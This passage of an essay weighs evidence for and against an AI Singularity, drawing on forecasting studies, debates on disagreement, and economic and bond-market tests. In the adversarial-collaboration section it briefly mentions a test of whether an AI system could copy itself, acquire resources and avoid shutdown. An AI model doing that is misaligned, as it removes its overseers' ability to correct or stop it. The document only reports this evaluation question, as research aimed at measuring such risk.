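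Part of this was visible beforehand. Some of the encouraging prices in the 1960s came from fixed-price contracts on which the manufacturers lost money, so the price trend did not reflect what reactors cost to build. In 1953 Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of the US Navy's reactors, had warned that a reactor on paper always looks simple, cheap and quick to build, while one under construction is late and expensive. The effects of later safety rules, long delays and high interest rates were much harder to predict. South Korea later controlled its costs better by repeatedly building similar reactors, so even in this case the obstacle differed between countries.

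Four cases with famous outcomes can't show how often trends stop, but they suggest what to ask while the outcome is still unknown. Is a way around the obstacle known to be physically possible? Will the next step be worth its price? Does the curve measure what people care about?

Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, so AI's shortage of training text looks more like a solvable problem, as Crookes's nitrogen shortage was, than a law of nature. There is no similar example to show that AI researchers can manage without large, slow experiments. The cost of training could also stop AI progress while further improvement is still technically possible, as the cost of fuel did with faster airliners.

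### Faith, money and the company people keep

People often explain why the other side wants to believe its argument instead of examining the argument itself. Popular Science called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds", a belief system based on science fiction. The belief does resemble a religion, since some believers expect a sudden event that will either destroy humanity or free it from illness and death. But that resemblance doesn't make their reasoning wrong, and critics who say the belief rests on faith still have to show that the evidence is missing.

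In his debate with Dvorsky, Naam made a more useful version of the criticism, that people treat the Singularity as the answer to everything, including disease, poverty and climate change. Anyone can check a prediction for this mistake. If someone predicts a cure for ageing because a Singularity is coming, one can ask which steps lead from faster AI research to the cure and how long the clinical trials would take.

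Skeptics have motives too. Dvorsky thought it had become fashionable to deny the Singularity because the word was associated with dubious futurism. A scientist who takes the idea seriously may fear looking foolish, and a person whose profession depends on human judgement has reason to hope machines won't replace it.

Agreement within a group can be weaker evidence than it seems. People who expect a Singularity are more likely to join AI companies or forums about AI, where they mostly hear believers' arguments. People who doubt it can spend years among colleagues who know the obstacles well. If a hundred members of either group agree because they read the same three essays, their agreement is closer to three pieces of evidence than to a hundred. The members may still know more than outsiders, especially if they work on AI every day.

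The most common suspicion is that believers have a financial motive. Altman and Musk, who both declared that the Singularity had arrived, run companies that need enormous investments, and investors pay more for a company that seems about to transform the world. People can also have a financial motive to express skepticism. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to describe its AI as an ordinary product, and writers can build careers on deflating hype as well as on spreading it.

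Knowing someone's motive is usually a reason to give their word less weight, but hardly ever a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose an executive would announce an approaching Singularity 80% of the time if one were coming and 60% of the time if none were. The announcement is then weak evidence for a Singularity, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. It would be evidence against one only if the executive were more likely to make it when no Singularity was coming, and wanting to attract investors doesn't normally have that effect.

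Motives matter most when people can't check a claim for themselves. If an AI company reports that its unreleased model has doubled the pace of its research, outsiders can't repeat the measurement, so they should consider what the company gains by saying so. But if the company publishes an equation and the data behind it, anyone can check both for mistakes.

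## What structured debates and past forecasts show

If people find one side convincing partly because they know less about the other side's reasons, studying both sides for weeks should make them disagree less. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

### Eight weeks of argument

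The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The institute found the eleven concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, through the effective altruism community and through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in short-range tournaments, and the other two were experts.

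For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate had dropped from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused only part of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

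Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The study was small, however, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, which may make them harder to persuade than most people.

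They were also debating catastrophe, which is a different question from the Singularity. A Singularity could go well, and AI could cause a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion, for instance by helping someone make a weapon. Someone could reasonably give a Singularity a 40% chance and a catastrophe 1%. The study is better evidence about how people respond to such arguments than about how likely a Singularity is.

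The institute also asked both groups to look for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main claim. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

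That number is small partly because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone whose estimate is 25% and who thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The average is still 25%, and the estimate will most likely move by less than five points. At least half the participants in each group had a question about as informative as this one, which is only 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen.

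A question can be a strong test of a forecast even when its expected effect on the forecast is small. The skeptics expected to learn little from the METR question because they saw only about a 1% chance that METR would report such abilities. But if it did, their estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise from about 0.1% to about 1%.

Other often-debated questions, including AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many abilities, turned out to be weak cruxes. The two groups also wanted different evidence, so much of what would reassure one group would not interest the other. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics' best questions were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

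The groups agreed much more about the long run, as their median answers show.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

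The answers about when AI will surpass human thinking and when it will replace humans as the dominant force are more relevant to the Singularity than the answers about catastrophe. The skeptics thought AI would very probably surpass people at most intellectual work this century, but expected it to take at least another 350 years to become the dominant force. If an intelligence explosion soon followed human-level AI, the delay would probably be much shorter. So either the skeptics doubted the explosion or they thought people could stay in charge of far more capable machines. The institute listed this delay among its unanswered questions.

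Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to general views about the world. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did when humans reached new continents. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted to see the dangerous abilities demonstrated. Eight weeks of discussion did not resolve this instance of the reference class problem.

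### Disagreement about causes and forecasts

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing opponents together. They used transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently broke each guest's arguments into premises, and a third combined their results. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about the same topic and sorted each clash by type. A clash counted as a root of the disagreement if it would remain after the speakers had settled all the others.

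On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes, such as whether a failure of AI control would be recoverable. Another 25.7% were about forecasts, such as how gradually AI's abilities would grow. Only 19.0% were about present facts, although facts made up 38.6% of the premises. Values accounted for 11.1%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both considered human extinction unacceptable, for example, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.

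The debate about jobs is closer to the dispute over the Singularity's economic effects, and forecasts made up 47.8% of its roots. Optimists expected new jobs to replace the old ones, as they had after earlier waves of automation. Some pessimists replied that AI would break this pattern because it automates thinking.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people may reason differently in private. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 model-extracted arguments they checked, but this did not test how well the models classified disagreements. Still, the results agree with the institute's much slower study, which suggests that collecting more facts about today's AI systems will settle less than people hope. Forecasts that can be checked soon and research into causes would help more.

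### Should a disagreement change anyone's mind?

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people reason perfectly, start from the same prior, and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that they both know them, and so on.

For example, say both people start by giving the Singularity a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9). One has private evidence that favours it by 6 to 1 and moves to 40%. The other has separate evidence that counts against it by 3 to 1 and moves to about 4%. When they announce these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. The combined evidence favours the Singularity by 2 to 1, so both should now say about 18%, even if neither describes their evidence.

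*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes two problems with applying the theorem to real disputes. People may not have the same prior, and it is hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. Believers and skeptics clearly have different priors, so they can share all their evidence and still disagree widely.

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argued that different priors do not excuse most disagreements, because people have no good reason to favour a prior just because it is their own. They concluded that people who keep disagreeing usually overrate their own judgement, and would criticise someone else for doing the same.

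Philosophers have discussed a simpler case, in which two people with equal ability and the same evidence reach different conclusions. David Christensen imagined two friends, usually equally accurate, who each calculate their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, so neither should feel confident. Adam Elga defended the equal-weight view, which says that each should treat the other's conclusion as being as likely to be right as their own. Thomas Kelly objected that this ignores the evidence itself. If the friend who got $43 calculated correctly, the calculation supports that answer whatever the other friend says, and the first friend may be entitled to keep it.

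In the debate about catastrophe, giving the two forecasts equal weight produces different answers depending on how they are averaged. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Averaging on a scale of odds that treats all tenfold differences alike gives 1.7%. These results support very different levels of government spending on prevention.

It is also unclear whether the two groups are equally reliable on this question. Superforecasters have the better general record, and AI experts know more about AI, but neither group has a record of predicting intelligence explosions. Elga himself pointed out that people who disagree about a large subject usually disagree about many related questions too, so each has a reason, based on their own views, to consider the other less reliable. Participants in the institute's study may have judged whom to trust in a similar way, because one of the most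 informative questions for either group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030.

The theory is more useful against extreme confidence. If a skeptic whose estimate is 0.12% gives 1% of the weight to the concerned group's 20%, the weighted arithmetic average is 0.32%, almost three times as high. To stay at 0.12%, the skeptic must either give the other group almost no weight or have a reason, such as a good record of predictions, to average in some other way.

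### Predictions with dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed, and all fifteen predictions were bound to have failed because human-level AI did not exist in 2012. For the same reason, everyone who had said that AI would take longer was bound to look right.

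The pattern of the dates is more informative. About a third of the experts' predictions (21 of 62) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. Forecasters who said "twenty years" in 1970 and in 2000 cannot both be right. Such a date is soon enough to make the work seem important, but the forecaster is unlikely to be embarrassed if it proves wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as other people's, but later accepted that a spreadsheet error had spoiled this comparison.

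There are good reasons to expect predictions about AI to be poor. Experts do best when they repeat a task often, can break it into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody predicting the first human-level AI has had such feedback. People are also better at predicting how long steady work will take than when someone will have a new idea, and it is unclear how many new ideas AI still needs.

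Kurzweil made many shorter-range predictions that people could check. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. Volunteers whom Armstrong recruited rated his 2009 predictions much more harshly, which shows how much a score can depend on the assessor. A later group judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 to be clearly wrong. Most of these predictions concerned products such as portable computers and virtual reality, so they mainly test his sense of how soon people would adopt a technology. He also predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. That forecast is more relevant to the singularity, but it doesn't test whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

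Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, is still open, but a forecast can lose credibility before its window closes. In an invented example, a forecaster gave the event an 80% chance of happening in those 26 years, spread evenly across them. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years will have passed. If the event has not happened by then, the chance that it will happen in the remaining four drops to 38%. AI's recent progress is a reason to raise that estimate, and the drop would have been smaller for a forecaster who had always expected the event late in the window.

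Skeptics have also made predictions that failed. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his midterm exam, and it earned a D. He then bet that no AI would earn A's on five of six of his exams by 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and earned an A. AI exceeded the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' S-curve at least as quickly. These failures count heavily against skeptics who base their doubts on what AI cannot do, but much less against those who expect AI to master exams and still hit a bottleneck in research.

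### The 2022 tournament

Famous predictions make a poor sample, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. A tournament avoids this by asking everyone the same questions in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts about threats to humanity from 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, events had settled 38 of its 172 questions, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

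Four of the questions concerned AI tests. Three were about MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

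| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more in all four cases. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the same general improvement in language models, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one or two of them alone.

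On green technology, the superforecasters were closer than the experts, though both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. These experts tended to expect more technological progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon removal. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

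Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, which were to assume nothing would change and to extend the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The result doesn't favour either side on the Singularity, because extending the trend in AI's abilities leads to a believer's forecast, while extending the trend in economic growth leads to a skeptic's.

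### Scores since 2025

Some forecasts about AI have been accurate, and others too high. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an earlier survey in which experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined prediction in a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* names one clear exception on benchmarks, a test of hacking skill called Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others had thought companies would hesitate to report high scores.

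The picture looks different once most of 2026 is included. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. Todd had some stake in the conclusion, since he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he also acknowledged that his own forecasts had underestimated progress.

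Company leaders' financial motives are therefore a poor reason to ignore what they say about the next year or two of AI. They can see unreleased models and their own companies' plans, which helps them a great deal in predicting next year's products. But this knowledge hardly helps them predict how research will go once machines do it, so their longer-term forecasts may be less reliable.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, the best-known scenario of an approaching intelligence explosion. Its predictions are unusually specific. In the scenario, AI programs better than a leading company's engineers by March 2027, and the explosion follows within the year. The group's own review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), concluded that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. At that pace, the 23 months from publication to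 superhuman programming would become 26 to 33, putting the milestone between about June 2027 and January 2028.

That is a good score for such a detailed forecast, even though the authors marked it themselves. But it covers only the years before the explosion, when people still do most of the research. A skeptic could have expected the same progress in those years without expecting an explosion to follow. In the same update, the authors added to their model the training needed to put software improvements to use. This lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff, even though events so far had roughly matched their forecast.

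### What forecasters expect now

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 results of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

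The dates apply only if the event happens, so the chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (half of 80%). The question is also about what panel members will agree on, which could differ from what is true. *Introducing LEAP* had earlier misdescribed a question of this type, and the institute corrected the text after readers found the error. Even so, 80% by 2100 is far above the 20% that Davidson obtained for general AI from past events alone. Most of these forecasters apparently consider AI's current abilities strong evidence.

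The institute also asked a question closer to the Singularity, about how important AI will be by 2040. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as farming, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Level 10 doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it is hard to see how AI could match the rise of humans by 2040 without a radical speed-up. A few very high answers can raise an average, so these figures don't show that the typical superforecaster is a believer.

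Both groups had moved upward since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters by 0.39 of a level and the experts by 0.20. This scale is not comparable with the probabilities in the 2023 debate, so the two results do not show exactly how much more nine months of events moved people than eight weeks of argument did. But the upward movement fits what the skeptics in that debate had said, that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory.

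The medians don't show how widely the panelists disagree, and quoting them alone would make the panel seem much more certain than its members are. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. On a very hard programming test, the panel's median forecasts were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

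### From benchmarks to explosions

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled questions in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-term risks. This weakens an argument believers sometimes make, that skeptical forecasters are probably wrong about the Singularity because they were wrong about AI's test scores.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the participant groups differed very little in accuracy and 38 questions are too few to rank people reliably. Accuracy may still be useful for judging long-range forecasts, but we can't use these scores to decide whose forecasts to trust.

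The evidence on forecasting skill also covers much shorter periods. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a study in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. That is impressive, but the year 2100 is about ninety times as far away. A good short-term record may also not last, since von Foerster's population formula produced some of its best forecasts after the trend behind it had begun to reverse.

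Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes two explanations that experts have offered for why forecasters underestimated AI. The first is bad luck. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so many wrong forecasts may amount to one mistake about 2022 to 2026, and the next mistake could go the other way. The second is that superforecasters' usual method, starting from how often something has happened and adjusting a little, fails in this field. People who reasoned from one big idea, that more computing power and data make better AI, did better.

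The bad-luck explanation predicts that forecasters who know about their earlier misses will err in both directions. One recent case counts against it. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster said 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours. The roughly accurate benchmark forecasts for 2025 support the bad-luck explanation a little, but the people who volunteer for such surveys may follow AI unusually closely.

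AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people, but Astral Codex Ten reports that they too have underestimated AI progress. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said that telling an AI system to adopt a believer's view doesn't help, because the system raises all its estimates about AI without working out the consequences.

Even if skeptical forecasters used the wrong method, the effect on the Singularity's probability depends on why they doubted it. The recent results are strong evidence against the view of someone who doubted that AI would ever do research. Someone who expected capable AI but low returns to research has much less reason to change their estimate. As a hypothetical example, if AI had a 60% chance of beating forecasts by this much when a Singularity is coming and a 40% chance when none is, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5. That would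 raise a skeptic's estimate from 2% to 3% and a believer's from 30% to 39%.

The ratio is low because people and growing computing power produced most of the progress on these benchmarks. A technology could have produced the same scores whether its returns to research were above or below the threshold for self-acceleration. Fast progress brings forward the date when AI can do most AI research, so it changes forecasts of when self-acceleration could begin more than forecasts of whether it will.

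More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

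## Tests in economic and market data

Benchmark scores and forecasting records don't show whether better AI will make the rest of the economy progress faster. Economic statistics can provide direct evidence if someone says in advance which figures should change. The clearest attempt to do this is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015). William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, built a growth model in which a Singularity can happen, worked out what should happen to the US economy beforehand, and looked for those signs. For these tests, he counted economic growth of more than 20% a year as a Singularity. He changed some of the tests in a 2017 revision, and a journal published the final version in 2021.

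### A Singularity without smarter designers

The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but overall economic growth did not speed up. Nordhaus explained that people need goods such as food, which phones cannot produce, and that making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. Cheap information can transform growth only if it can replace those other inputs.

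His model has two inputs. Information capital, K, is computers and software, and its productivity, A, rises by a fixed percentage every year. Labour, L, stands for everything scarce. Then

growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

where α is roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, determines what happens to α. If it is above 1, businesses switch to computers so readily that α rises towards 100%. If it is below 1, α falls towards zero, and growth slows to the pace of the scarce input.

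As α approaches 100%, computers produce nearly everything, including more computers, and growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and computers that improve by 10% a year. Growth exploded after about 70 years. The workers' share of income fell towards zero, but by year 80 their wages were rising by 200% a year.

The delay is long because capital's share, α, rises slowly. In the standard version of this model, the ratio α/(1 − α) grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker, where σ is the elasticity. If σ is 1.25 and effective capital per worker grows by 10% a year, the ratio grows by only about 2% a year, and capital's share takes roughly 90 years to rise from 40% to 80%. If σ is 1.5, it takes about 55 years. The share rises sooner in Nordhaus's simulated economy because faster growth also increases investment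 in computers.

Nordhaus tested whether machines were gradually replacing labour across the economy. A Singularity of this kind would give decades of warning if computers kept improving at a fixed rate. An intelligence explosion is a different mechanism, in which AI would raise that rate, so it might not give as much warning.

He also considered whether consumers could speed up growth by spending more on the goods that improve fastest. American spending since 1929 had shifted slightly the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. Even a strong shift could only bring the economy up to the pace of its fastest industry, so he concentrated on production.

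### Six signs in the US economy

The table gives the six production tests from the 2017 revision. The 2015 version also tested for faster wage growth and an accelerating fall in the price of capital goods, and found neither.

| What should happen before a Singularity | What the data showed | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, with estimates on both sides | – |
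| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | – |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by 0.47 percentage points a year after 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly than output | – |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Its share rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Over a century away |
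| Productivity speeds up outside the computer industries | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | – |

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is the most important number and the least certain. For 1948–2014, Nordhaus estimated it at 1.08 if technology had favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if technology had steadily favoured one of them. The first figure eventually leads to explosive growth and the second to stagnation. The elasticity can also change, so data from decades when machines assisted workers are a poor guide to what happens once machines can do the whole job. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none removes the need for pilots.

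**Productivity.** This test looks better for believers than it did when Nordhaus wrote. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly figures are volatile, and growth over the whole year to that quarter was 1.9%. That is above the average of about 1.5% for 2007–2019 but well below the nearly 3% of 1995–2005, when businesses were adopting personal computers and the internet. Nobody has established how much of the improvement is due to AI. Some of it may come from the reorganisation of work after the pandemic or from ordinary investment.

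**Capital's share.** Labour received 53.8% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2025, according to the same agency, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. Capital and other income made up the remaining 46.2%, close to the roughly 45% implied by Nordhaus's trend, which still points to a date just before 2100. The rise in capital's share is weak evidence about AI because it began long before today's systems existed. Nordhaus warned that some of it might reflect housing or measurement errors, and many economists also point to the growing market power of large companies.

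**Investment.** AI has had its clearest economic effect on investment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. In the autumn of 2025, the economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of the year. His calculation does not subtract imports, an important omission because the United States imports much of this equipment and GDP counts only domestic production.

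Even this boom is small beside the existing capital stock. American private capital is worth more than $60 trillion, so $760 billion a year would raise computing's share of it by at most about 1.3 percentage points a year, even if none of the equipment wore out. At that rate, information capital would take more than fifty years to reach the 80% share that Nordhaus associated with a take-off. If spending doubled every year, information capital would reach that share in about eight years, but spending in the eighth year would be about three times the present US GDP, which is possible only if the economy is already growing explosively. Continued doubling would therefore fit a Singularity better than an ordinary boom, but two years of data are too few to show whether spending will keep doubling.

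**Hidden productivity.** Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that the statistics were missing rapid productivity growth in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy about three-quarters of all information technology. If the technology were improving much faster than the statistics show, the airlines and factories that use it would show large, unexplained gains in productivity. Only makers of computers and electronics had such gains, at about 8% a year.

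His calculation for consumers contains an arithmetic mistake. He supposed that measured productivity growth in the technology consumers buy, which makes up about 2.5% of GDP, was too low by 10 percentage points a year, and concluded that growth for the whole economy was understated by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points. That is a substantial error when productivity grows by 1% a year, but growth anywhere near 20% would still show up in the data.

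### What lenders should charge before a Singularity

Investors may react to the prospect of a Singularity long before it affects output. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed testing for this by watching long-term real (after-inflation) interest rates. People who expect to be far richer in thirty years have little reason to save now and would rather borrow, while people who expect to be dead have no reason to save. Lenders therefore become scarce and interest rates rise whether investors expect AI to bring abundance or extinction.

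Suppose either event would make a bond's final payment almost worthless to its owner, and investors put the probability of either happening during the bond's life of h years at p. They will then pay only (1 − p) times the usual price, which raises the annual yield by −ln(1 − p)/h. The table gives this rise in percentage points.

| Chance of the event during the bond's life | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
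|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

A 50% chance within ten years would be obvious, but a 10% chance within thirty years would be almost impossible to detect, because real yields often move by 0.4 points within a few months.

Earlier studies had found only a modest link between growth and real interest rates, or even a negative one. Chow and colleagues argued that many of these studies had measured real rates badly, by subtracting a rough estimate of future inflation from ordinary yields. They instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They found similar results using inflation forecasts for 89 countries. But the growth periods overlap heavily, so there are few independent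 cases, and normal growth rates differ by only a few percentage points. The evidence is therefore a weak guide to what investors would do if they expected growth of 30% a year.

When Chow and colleagues first posted the argument in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. The 30-year US real yield was then about 1.5%, and by the end of 2025 it was about 2.6%. If AI caused the whole increase, the formula implies that investors raised their estimate of the event's chance within thirty years from zero to about 28%.

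However, there are other possible causes, including central banks' increases in short-term rates and heavy government borrowing. A Reuters column suggested that bond markets might at last be adjusting to AI spending, but noted that inflation from higher oil prices had added to the move. Policymakers disagree too. According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise interest rates, while Stephen Miran argued when he was a governor that fiscal policies such as higher tariffs were pushing the underlying rate down. Barr's reason is strong business investment, which a useful technology could produce without a Singularity.

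The 10-year yield is more informative because the effect should be larger. It was just under 2% at the end of 2025. If it would otherwise have been zero, investors gave the event at most a 17% chance within ten years. If it would have been −1%, roughly its level in 2021, they gave it at most about a 25% chance. By the simple theory, bond investors did not share the views of the most confident believers.

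### Yields that moved the wrong way

If the theory is right, long-term yields should rise when AI progresses faster than expected. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

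Taken literally, the simple theory would mean that each release made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme event. Over all 30 releases, expected annual growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme event by 2.9 points, and changes that large are implausible. The sample of 30 dates is also small, and the result weakens in some checks that leave out two or three of them. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields moved in the opposite direction after companies released models that anyone can download and modify.

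Economists have suggested that good news about AI could lower yields, because the gains might go mostly to shareholders while workers who fear for their wages save more in safe bonds. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents a different model, in which rates rise substantially before the technology arrives. If one economist can reasonably derive both results, a low interest rate is much weaker evidence against a Singularity than it first appeared.

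Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects growth to bring only more of today's goods will have little use for extra money later, but someone who expects a cure for ageing to be on sale in 2050 has a good reason to save.

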